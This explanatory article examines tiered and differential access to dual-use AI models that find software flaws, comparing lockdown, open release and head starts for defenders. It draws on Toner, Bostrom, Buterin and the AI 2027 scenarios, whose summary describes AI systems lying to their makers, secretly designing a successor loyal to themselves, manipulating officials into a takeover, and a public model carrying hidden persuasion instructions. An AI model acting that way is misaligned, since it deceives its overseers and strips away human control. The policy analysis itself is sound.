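# Tiered access to capable AI: futures between lockdown and open release

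## What is tiered access to AI?

Under tiered access, an AI developer gives different groups of users different capabilities, or the same model under different restrictions, depending on how thoroughly it has vetted them. For example, a security firm that has proved its identity and purpose might get a version that the public cannot use. Researchers discussed the idea for years, and developers tried parts of it, before the current programmes began in 2026.

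Tiered access matters most for dual-use capabilities, which serve both defence and attack. Nearly all software contains flaws, and some let an outsider read private data or take control of a machine. A model that can find such flaws by reading a program's code can do so for anyone who asks. The program's maintainers would use the answer to write a correction, called a patch, and send it to their users, while a criminal group would use it to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. A patch protects users only once they install it, so the harm depends heavily on which group asks first, and by how long.

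### Three families of future

Accounts of where AI is heading differ over who will hold such a model. In one group, called lockdown here, the developer or a state keeps the flaw-finding model to itself and almost no one outside can use it. The holder might run it on important software and pass the findings to the maintainers. For this to last, the holder has to keep its secrets and behave well, and rivals have to fail to build their own model or choose not to. The holder must also defend everyone's software, which is hard because much of the world's code is private and the holder cannot see it.

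Open diffusion is the opposite case. The model soon reaches anyone who wants it, through a public product or a downloadable file, so a hospital's technicians get it on the same day as a gang that wants to extort money from the hospital. Some people expect this future because they think nobody can prevent it. Others welcome it, which also requires believing either that defenders will do at least as well as attackers when both get the tool at the same time, or that a monopoly over the tool would be worse than the attacks.

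With tiered access, the makers of operating systems and browsers, security firms and some government agencies get the full model. Everyone else waits, or gets a version whose safeguards (training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with certain requests) block the writing of exploits. Differential access is a narrower term for tiers designed to give defenders an advantage over attackers. A developer that reserves its strongest model for a few vetted business partners for commercial reasons is using tiered access but not differential access.

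Tiered access works very differently depending on whether vetted users get the model before the public or instead of the public. If they get it before, defenders have a head start, which is the time between their getting a capability and attackers getting an equivalent by any route. (Helen Toner's related term, the adaptation buffer, covers the gap between frontier models having a capability and its being widely available.) If they get it instead, the restriction has no planned end, and the result looks more like lockdown with more approved users. Tiered access can also resemble open diffusion, since a head start of a few days makes little difference.

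### Hosted and open-weight models

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training, which is expensive, produces the weights, and they determine how the model behaves. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the file on its own servers, and users send requests to it through a website or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can download it, run it and change it.

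Tiered access requires control over who can use which abilities, and only hosting the model makes that control dependable. The host of the flaw-finding model can require users to log in, check their identities, allow exploit-writing for some accounts but not others, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts that misbehave. It can also withdraw an ability from everybody if that ability turns out worse than expected. None of this works on a copy on someone else's computer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Users can remove the safeguards with little money or effort by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune. Licence terms are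 a poor substitute for the host's controls. The study cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly forbade.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the fullest early account of why hosting matters. Shevlane argues that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and that hosting lets them use it without copying it. He compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. The developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, through either the model's design or procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building another one. Publishing the weights removes the modification and reproduction controls, which lets users escape the use controls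 as well.

Shevlane thinks a developer cannot publish only the harmless part of a dual-use technology, because no amount of published know-how allows the good uses and rules out the bad. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its developers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, and then they could use it without restriction.

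As an intermediate option, a developer can give a model's weights to a few partners under contract. This is a form of tiered access, but the developer cannot take the weights back, and one careless recipient can undermine the restriction.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Much of the thinking about these futures takes the form of scenarios. A scenario describes one course that events might take, in enough detail for a reader to check whether each step follows from the one before. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date so that others can score it afterwards. An example of a forecast is "There is a 60% chance that by the end of next year a downloadable model will find flaws as well as today's best hosted one." A scenario might describe what a browser maker, a ransomware gang and a government would each do in the following month, and its author may think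 it unlikely but still worth writing.

Detail makes a scenario more vivid and less probable, although readers tend to find detailed scenarios more likely. If a story needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 33%. A scenario is useful because it shows which step the outcome depends on, and that can be informative even if the whole story never comes true.

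Two works behind the debate on access use scenarios in this way. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, imagines an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and works out what a government could do in that position. Bostrom calls the truth of the general hypothesis he builds on this scenario an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. *d/acc: one year later* (2025), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, opens in 2042 with a new virus that air filters, pocket air testers and open-source vaccine instructions reduce to a non-event within two months. Buterin attaches no probability to the story and uses it to show what a well-defended society might look like. When an author does attach dates and odds to a story, those parts are forecasts, and readers can hold the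 author to them.

### The arguments behind lockdown and open diffusion

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no technology can be un-invented. He hypothesises that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, no body can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would choose mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. If enough people have a sufficiently destructive tool, at least one of those few will be among them. This reasoning makes lockdown look like the only safe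 course.

It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to the flaw-finding model. Bostrom sets the bar for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade, and ordinary cyberattacks fall far short of that. He also allows that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable. Users can close a software flaw by installing a patch, but there may be no equivalent protection against a nuclear explosion. So where defence is possible, the argument for permanent restriction is weaker, and there is instead an argument for restricting access while flaws are repaired. Bostrom proposes something similar for biology, where the choice resembles the one between hosted and open-weight models: a few closely monitored providers would make DNA to order, and not everyone could buy a machine to make their own.

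Buterin worries more about whoever controls the technology. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he reports an informal poll about a technology too dangerous for anyone to use freely. Across three platforms, and with three different candidates for monopolist, respondents overwhelmingly preferred delaying it by ten years to letting anyone monopolise it. In his response to the AI debate, quoted by the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained, he objects to plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He instead proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means building technologies that shift the balance towards defence without giving central authorities more power.

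People who favour open diffusion can draw on this, but Buterin does not argue for releasing every model. In the 2025 essay he criticises those who want decentralised progress but neglect defence. He writes that where attack is easier than defence, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who poses as a protector and stays in power permanently. He also opposes centrally controlled defensive programmes, because the centre is often the source of the risk. This second criticism applies directly to tiered access, because someone has to decide who counts as a defender.

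### From GPT-2 to differential access

The idea of a middle course is related to an older principle, differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and hastening protective ones. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that funders and regulators influence the order in which inventions arrive. Its model is low-emission energy, which reduces the harm that other technologies do. The approach requires foreseeing a technology's effects and being able to change its timing, both of which the paper finds "sometimes viable". An early abstract adds that the approach can still help when a harmful technology has already spread widely. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps the proposal but drops the old name.

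Differential development, which hastens defensive technology and delays offensive technology, does not work for the flaw-finding model because the same model serves both purposes. The remaining option is to change the order in which people get the model, an approach called differential access.

OpenAI had already tried a version of this in 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text. It published a much smaller version but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive writing at scale. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the result, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give others time to discuss the implications. In May it adopted staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and sharing the biggest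 ones early with partners in AI and security. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size model. Four research institutions were studying the unreleased model, and OpenAI had drafted a legal agreement for such sharing. In November, nine months after the announcement, it published the full weights and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

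GPT-2 is useful evidence about replication, which took other groups about six months at most. It is much weaker evidence about the value of a head start, because the observable danger was modest and the partners, who mainly studied misuse and detection, had no flaws to repair before the public got the model.

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and let approved users access the model through an interface, which Shevlane took as an early example of structured access. To the objection that such a system gives AI companies too much power, he replied that other bodies could make the decisions about access, or governments could regulate them. In 2023 OpenAI opened a $1 million grant programme for cybersecurity so that advanced AI would benefit defenders "first and most". The programme funded defensive projects in increments of $10,000 but did not restrict anyone else's access to its models. By May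 2025 policy researchers were using "differential access" for a fuller scheme, in which developers shape access to cyber capabilities to favour defenders and tighten restrictions as the capabilities grow.

### Leaks, replication and political pressure

A tiered arrangement works only while people outside it lack the capability. One way they can get it is through a leak, meaning unapproved access. If an intruder gets into a security firm's account on the hosted flaw-finder, the damage is limited because the developer can close the account. But if a thief copies the weights, the model becomes open-weight for him and anyone he gives it to.

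Replication can end the head start without a breach. Once another developer trains a model that finds the same flaws, or someone publishes an open-weight model that does, the first developer's precautions stop mattering, however good they were. The head start can last no longer than the replication lag, which is the time it takes for such a model to appear.

Political pressure can lead the people who run the access controls to change their decisions about access, even though the controls themselves still work. A government might demand access for its own agencies or the exclusion of a foreign bank, customers whom the developer turned away might complain to legislators, or officials might order the model's release or withdrawal.

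Bostrom's story of the easy bomb contains all three. Disgruntled employees and spies carry the secret out of the government laboratories, scientists in other countries discover it independently, and the ban on physics research meets legal and political challenges. Those challenges are harder to answer because the government cannot publicly explain the reason for the ban.

How well an arrangement has to hold up depends on its purpose. Permanent restriction has to survive all of this indefinitely, while a head start has to survive it only until defenders have finished. If the makers of a browser need three months to fix the flaws the model finds and get the patches installed, a leak in the fourth month does little harm, but a leak in the first week removes nearly all the benefit of the head start.

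## Why would giving defenders a head start help?

The argument for a head start has five steps.

1. A developer trains a model with a dangerous dual-use capability, such as finding flaws in software.
2. Other people will have the same capability sooner or later, whatever the developer does.
3. Defenders who have it in the meantime can reduce the damage that attackers will later do with it.
4. Defenders achieve less if they get it on the same day as the attackers, or never.
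5. The developer should therefore give it to defenders first.

People who think a restriction can last will prefer lockdown, because they don't accept that the capability must spread. A head start will also seem like a pointless delay in releasing a useful model to anyone who thinks defenders are too slow to use the time.

### Why access limits run out

Training the best model in the world costs more every year, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, matching it costs less every year. The claim that capabilities spread rests on this contrast. Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, builds her case on it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

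Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expected developers to spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run in 2024, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Epoch AI, 2024). Matching an older model, however, gets cheaper over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the fall to better chips and training methods. These improvements reduce the budget needed to train a model of a given strength (the "access effect") and increase the strength of the model a given budget can produce (the "performance effect"). The leading developers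 therefore keep moving ahead while older capabilities become cheap.

Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy has a frontier target if it concerns whichever models are most advanced at the time, for instance because a government wants to know who is close to human-level AI. Few organisations can train such models, and the computing clusters may contain hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so officials know where to look. A policy has a fixed-capability target if it concerns a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the US power grid. More people can reach that level every year. Export controls on chips can limit who builds the largest clusters, but they can't stop someone who puts eight chips in a basement.

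Most misuse requires a fixed level of capability. A gang that wants to extort money from a hospital needs a model good enough to break in, and that model is no less useful to the gang if a better one exists elsewhere. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept falling since 1945. At first, inspectors could have watched the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. With AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

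She concludes that access limits aimed at a fixed capability can delay its spread but cannot stop it, and that making them permanent would require increasingly intrusive surveillance for less and less effect. Writers at the law and policy site Just Security similarly concluded that Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, its flaw-finding model, to selected organisations in April 2026 may slow the spread of such abilities but will not prevent it.

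The adaptation buffer is the time that remains before a capability becomes widely available, and Toner sees two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay wide availability, for example by keeping new models private for a while, or people can see the capability coming sooner. Suppose tests in January show each version of a model getting better at finding software flaws, and the developer correctly predicts that the June version will match a professional. Software companies can then hire staff and list their most important systems before the June version exists. This doesn't delay attackers, but it gives defenders five more months. Toner's own example is biology, where OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

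Forecasts help least when capabilities arrive in jumps, and new capabilities often emerge unexpectedly, according to a 2026 analysis in the national security publication Lawfare. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that through most of 2025 people were reporting AI-discovered security flaws in single or double digits. One Anthropic model found more than 500 in February 2026, and two months later Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious ones. It was easy to predict that the numbers would rise, but hard to predict how much they would rise at each step. Toner herself raises a worse case, in which somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The buffer might then be over before anyone knew it had started.

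### The stricter alternative

Toner was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues for keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other "rogue actors". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They model their three-part plan on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

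Compute security means knowing where the advanced chips are. Sellers would need a licence that names each chip and its recipient, inspectors would check that the chips are still there, and the chips could report their location and shut down if smuggled abroad. Information security protects the weights and the research behind them. Hendrycks and his co-authors aim this at terrorists and at insiders who might publish a model out of conviction. They do not try to keep out the most capable states, because that could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. AI security covers the safeguards on models that the public can use, including identity checks. A virologist with a legitimate need could get dual-use help after verification, so even this strict plan includes a small tiered-access scheme.

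Some proponents of tiered access argue that governments should let a technology spread widely if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They would restrict AI for biology because cures take longer to develop than pathogens take to spread. They would also restrict AI for attacks on critical infrastructure, since operators of power and water systems often leave software unpatched for years, either because they cannot stop the machinery or because the company that wrote the software has closed.

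Falling costs are a serious problem for the chip controls. Hendrycks and his co-authors defend the controls by citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. That is a good reason to think a group without chips will not build the best model, but we can infer little from it about how long a given capability stays expensive. The access effect means that the number of chips needed for that capability keeps falling.

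Their view of the balance between attack and defence is also open to dispute. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and considers how AI might change each. Defenders decide how their networks are built and can watch what happens inside them, while attackers choose the time and the target and need to succeed only once. Lohn found the field too varied for a single answer. This weakens a general case for restriction, but a water company that cannot install patches is still vulnerable.

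Toner describes the three authors as wanting to prevent the spread of such models indefinitely. But in the April 2025 edition of their paper, they write that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution" and that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. They also propose an international ban, with no end date, on publishing the weights of models with the skill of an expert virologist. The practical disagreement is therefore over what to do if the defence is still not ready when the delay ends. Toner would let the capability spread and put the effort into coping with it. She adds that when she presses people who argue for nonproliferation, many turn out to mean a delay of a year or two.

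Unpatched infrastructure is still a problem for both sides. If power grid operators take years to install a patch, a head start of a few months will barely help them, even if the developer guards its model well.

### Shutting defenders out

A developer that keeps a capability to itself also keeps it from defenders. Researchers at IAPS argued in 2025 that this can leave the public worse off, because attackers can use open-weight models slightly behind the frontier, steal a restricted model or, if they work for a government, build their own. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software has none of these options. The researchers called the result an "offensive overhang", in which organisations become steadily more exposed to attackers using abilities that the organisations cannot get.

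*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. Under restriction, well-resourced attackers and ordinary defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Each group finds one at a constant rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ. On average, restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders exactly when the attackers' λ is higher. Commey's starting values, which are assumptions and not measurements, are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 12.6 and 17 months. After one year, attackers would have a 61% chance of holding a substitute and defenders a 50% chance. Open release at the start would have raised both figures to 100%, a gain of 39 points for attackers and 50 for defenders.

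The overhang argument supports getting the model to defenders, but open release would also give it to amateurs. A teenager or a small-time fraudster has almost no chance of getting a substitute for a restricted model, so release raises their chance of access from nearly zero to 100%. Commey does not conclude that developers should release, and shows that any of the policies compared can come out best under some assumptions. Vetting can get the model to defenders without also giving it to amateurs.

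This reply works only for defenders whom the developer approves and who can make use of their access. Advanced models are expensive to run at full strength. The price per unit of text processed has been falling, but the cost of record performance on several standard tests has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), because the best results now take far more processing. IAPS puts the running costs of Mythos at about five times those of its predecessor, and doubts that independent researchers will spend thousands of dollars to report flaws to projects that pay little or nothing for them. For a small organisation that cannot afford these costs, the overhang remains even with an approved account.

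In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders would not be safe enough if they got a new model on the same day as everybody else, because defence takes more steps than attack. An attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit and use it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. They represent this as a game in which an AI laboratory first chooses who gets its new model and when, and then a defender and an attacker race over a set of flaws. In each round both sides attempt one step at the same time, and a better model raises the chance that the step succeeds. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the flaw was.

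In this game the defender's result depends on the gap between the two sides' models, and improving both equally does not help and can hurt. Public release gives both sides the new model and an embargo leaves both with the old one, so only early access for the defender creates a gap. The finding about embargoes depends partly on Landolt and colleagues' assumption that the attacker cannot obtain the new model independently. They also used a panel of language models in place of human experts to estimate how much AI helps at each step. The game is better evidence that the defender's extra steps matter than for any particular length of head start.

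Software security has worked on a similar principle for years. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and publishes it after about 90 days, which gives the vendor time to write a patch and a reason to hurry. Landolt and colleagues point out that this only works if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. When many people can run a model that finds it, the flaw does not stay secret for 90 days. They therefore want defenders to get early access to the model as well as early notice of individual flaws.

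Some people are more optimistic and think that whoever has the newest model can always defend against older ones. Toner thinks this will work in some cases, but Lohn gives reasons to doubt it as a general rule. A cheap, weak model can win if the outcome depends on the number of attacks, and a stronger model has no advantage on a simple enough task. If a hospital hasn't fixed an old flaw in its server, an attacker with last year's model can get in, whatever model the hospital's supplier is using.

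### Adapting to a capability once it is out

Restricting access is only one way a society can respond to a dangerous capability. Bernardi and colleagues classify the options by where they act in a chain of events: a developer creates a capability, people get access to it, somebody uses it harmfully, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. "Capability-modifying" interventions act on the first two links, through safeguards, staged release and similar measures. Adaptive interventions take the spread of the capability as given and act on the rest. For an attack on infrastructure, a society might make the attempt harder or riskier (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence), or keep spare equipment and repair plans to limit the effects if it succeeds (remedy).

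The authors compare restricting advanced AI and adapting to it with cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world. They want more work on adaptation to complement restrictions, and their reasoning is close to Toner's. As training gets cheaper, a regulator who wants to control a fixed capability has to supervise more and smaller developers, perhaps eventually individual citizens. The authors also argue that better adaptation would make open models safer to publish, which matters because restrictions block virology students as well as terrorists.

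Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, make this argument more strongly in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They object to what they call extraordinary interventions. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that have not happened yet, burdens people who are not responsible for them, and bypasses the normal legislative process. They think nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, which would fail if a breakthrough made training cheap, and that it can delay the spread of capable AI by a few months at most. Governments that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models and then access to hosted ones, and Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates where they would stop.

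Kapoor and Narayanan draw their main precedent from software testing. Fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale that no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and deeper access to their own systems, and fuzzers became a standard part of defence. Still, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions can cause harm. They recall that in the early years of internet worms, fifteen-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that government action might have reduced the damage. They accept that restricting access to advanced models "might be helpful in the short run", and that voluntary testing of models before release, done well, could give defenders more time.

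That concession brings Kapoor and Narayanan close to Toner. They disagree with supporters of restriction mainly about where money and political effort should go, and the evidence that resilience can be relied on instead is weak. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven and largely untested, and there is little concrete evidence that most measures work. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call governments' record underwhelming. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the US federal government finds difficult, whereas restricting a handful of companies takes one order from the president. A plan that depends on governments becoming good at ordinary policy within a few months is not obviously safer than one that depends on restricting those companies.

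A head start restricts access to give people time to adapt, but it can also tempt them not to. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare a wasted head start to China's "zero Covid" policy. Strict controls kept the virus out for two years, but the vaccines were weaker than the Western ones and too few old people took them, and a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended. Ee and Kraprayoon, two of the researchers behind the original proposal for differential access, now argue that managing access is not enough. Somebody also has to decide which defenders need help first, turn models into tools that a water company can use, and send engineers to install them.

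### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the parts of the argument fit together and are not a forecast.

Suppose a developer gives a flaw-finding model to vetted defenders. Their head start ends when the model leaks, somebody replicates it or the developer releases it to the public, whichever comes first. If the developer plans to release the model after 12 months, a leak would come in month 20 and a rival will match the model in month 6, the head start lasts 6 months. Postponing the release to month 18 would not make it longer.

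Defenders need d months to organise themselves before they fix anything. After that, they halve the number of exposed systems every h months. The share they have fixed when the head start ends is

share fixed = 1 − 2^(−(H − d)/h)

as long as H is greater than d, and zero otherwise. Take d = 1 and h = 5. A head start of 6 months leaves 5 months of work, which is one halving, so the defenders have fixed half the systems. The table also gives the average time for which a system stays open to attack once attackers have the tool, on the assumption that defenders carry on at the same pace.

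| Arrangement | Share fixed when attackers get the tool | Average exposure per system after that |
|---|---|---|
| Open release on day one (H = 0) | 0% | 8.2 months |
| Head start of 4 months | 34% | 4.8 months |
| Head start of 6 months | 50% | 3.6 months |
| Head start of 12 months | 78% | 1.6 months |
| Lockdown that fails after 12 months | 0% | 8.2 months, a year later |
| Lockdown that never fails | none needed | none |

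If a lockdown fails after a year, defenders end up where open release would have left them, but a year later. They can use that year for precautions that do not require the model. The developer could also search for flaws in other people's software itself, as the first section described, which would raise the 0%. But the fixing that depends on outsiders having the model will not have begun. Lockdown beats a head start only if it lasts a very long time.

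Supporters of open release would object to using the same h for every row, because a public model recruits many more defenders. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), open release can strengthen a society's resilience in ways that closed models cannot, but it lowers overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers gain the capability. If the extra help halves h to 2.5 months, average exposure under open release falls from 8.2 months to 4.6. That is slightly better than a 4-month head start that ends in a leak, if the extra defenders still have no access after the leak. It is worse than a 4-month head start followed by public release, which would bring in the same extra help with a third of the systems already fixed. A developer that intends to give defenders a head start therefore has good reason to open access to everyone once it learns that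 attackers have equivalent capability.

The results depend heavily on h. With a 12-month head start, defenders fix 98% of systems if h is 2 months and 40% if it is 15 months. Both values are plausible, depending on the defender. A browser maker can update most of its users quickly, whereas only 15% of the industrial operators in one survey cited by IAPS applied patches monthly or more often. Some systems will never get a patch. If one in five never does, a 12-month head start protects 63% of systems instead of 78%, and even a longer one can't protect more than 80%.

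Shortening the delay d by a month helps as much as lengthening the head start H by a month, because the formula depends only on the difference between them. This is Toner's point about forecasting in another form. If defenders need 4 months to organise themselves, a 4-month head start achieves nothing and a 6-month one fixes 24%. A good forecast lets them organise before the model exists, without requiring the developer to keep the model secure for longer.

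The formula also treats H as known, when in practice nobody can say when a leak or a rival model will come. Commey's condition for a useful window is that defenders finish before both the planned release and the moment when attackers get a substitute. Write λ for the monthly rate at which attackers get one, τ for the planned release date, and μ for the rate of fixing, which is 0.693/h. The average share fixed is then

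e^(−λd) × μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)(τ − d)))

Commey assumes that well-resourced attackers obtain a substitute for the restricted model at a rate of 0.95 a year. At that rate, defenders with a planned 12-month head start fix about 53% of systems on average, compared with 78% if the 12 months were certain. The planned head start is worth roughly as much as a guaranteed six and a half months. Planning for a longer one adds little, because the attackers will probably have a substitute by then.

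Two assumptions may make the head start look more useful than it is. The first is that harm falls in proportion to the share of systems fixed. An attacker who can choose among targets will attack the ones that remain unfixed, and if these are hospitals and waterworks, fixing 78% of systems may prevent much less than 78% of the damage. Patches can also increase the risk to unpatched systems, since each patch helps attackers find the flaw it closes. IAPS reports that the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to a working exploit fell from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours by April 2026.

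The other assumption is that defenders only have to do this once. Mythos found many flaws that earlier models and decades of human testing had missed. If its successors do the same, developers will have to arrange a new head start for each generation, and defenders will begin each one with a backlog from the last.

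## Which future scenarios include tiered access?

In the worked example, the people with early access repaired software. Several well-known scenarios also give some people early access, but few of them use it to make repairs. Most are the developer's researchers, government officials and military leaders, who use the strongest models to build better ones or to get ahead of a rival country. So these scenarios include a lot of tiered access but very little differential access.

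### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors present the story as their best guess, based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for the main events, although their median dates were later. In July 2025 they pushed their median for a key milestone back by a year and a half.

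OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it, and competition largely determines when it releases models to the public. OpenBrain first uses Agent-1 internally, then releases it in early 2026, after several public models, one of them open-weight, have caught up with its previous product. Agent-1 is good at hacking and could help terrorists design biological weapons. The safeguard is training that should make it refuse malicious requests.

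Agent-2 follows in January 2027, and OpenBrain doesn't release it. The official reason is danger, but *AI 2027* puts the word "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing the decision, and OpenBrain mainly wants to use the model for its own research. The only people who know what Agent-2 can do are the team that built it, the company's leadership and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies in parallel, which find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. The Department of Defense sees this as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. Nobody in the story suggests giving the makers of browsers or hospital software early access to find flaws in their own products.

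In February, Chinese agents steal the weights, using an insider's administrator credentials to copy them in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. OpenBrain's security at this point is meant to stop insiders and the best criminal gangs, but not a state, so the officials' lead over China with this model lasts about a month. The thieves do not pass the weights on to criminals. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the story, uses them to speed up its research, and retaliatory American cyberattacks on it do little damage.

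In July 2027, competitors release models that approach the ones OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3, which it has had since March. Outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini one week before the public. One of them fine-tunes it on published data about biological weapons and finds that it can give amateurs detailed instructions for making one. OpenBrain releases it anyway, because the model resists jailbreaking and the weights stay on the company's servers.

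America's allies do worse than its consumers for a while. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the institute learns nothing about the models OpenBrain uses internally. In August the White House gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) limited access to some copies of Agent-3. By October they are furious to learn that a much stronger Agent-4 exists.

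That month a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 appears to be working against its makers. A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings.

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee carries on, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Access to Agent-5 is expensive and at first limited to the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders. They talk to it for hours a day and come to trust its advice, which helps it take over the government. In mid-2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public after showing that it would always refuse malicious requests, a finding that *AI 2027* notes is true. The AI systems still kill nearly everyone in 2030. Vetting users does not prevent this because the danger comes from the model itself.

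In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain vets several dozen outside experts in AI safety and brings them into the project. With their help, the company questions isolated copies of Agent-4, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts the model down. This is the scenario's clearest example of differential access, because vetted outsiders get a dangerous system early and use that access to make the world safer. The government then merges OpenBrain's American competitors into the company, and a committee of executives and officials controls the strongest models. Safer-4, the first superintelligent model in this ending, appears in April 2028. The public gets a smaller version a month later, with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI.

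Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they recommend neither ending of *AI 2027*. Their team has since published a plan it does recommend, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about it, describe a verified deal between the US and China that delays superintelligence until 2040 while people solve the safety problems and spread the technology's power widely. Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, makes a similar case in Axios' *First look* (2026), which reports on a call for AI development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Such a plan gives everyone more time to adapt because the leading developers slow down, so vetting matters less, though it can still determine who gets each model first.

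### The British government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, wrote the five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) so that civil servants could test policies against them. The report gives no probabilities, and it leaves out any action by the British government so that departments can add their own. A British trusted-access programme therefore could not appear in any of the five, even if the office thought one likely.

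The office built the futures from six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, including "distribution and model access". At 1, a few companies and countries monopolise advanced AI, closed models far outperform open-weight ones, and high costs and "contained releases" limit what the public can use. At 5, many developers compete, open-weight models are about as good as closed ones, and everyone can afford the best systems. The score combines market concentration, price, the quality of open-weight models and deliberate restriction, so a country could score low if two companies sold cheap access to everybody or if the army kept the best model for itself. When the health department adapted the scenarios, it interpreted access as having the infrastructure to run AI at scale, which has little to do with vetting.

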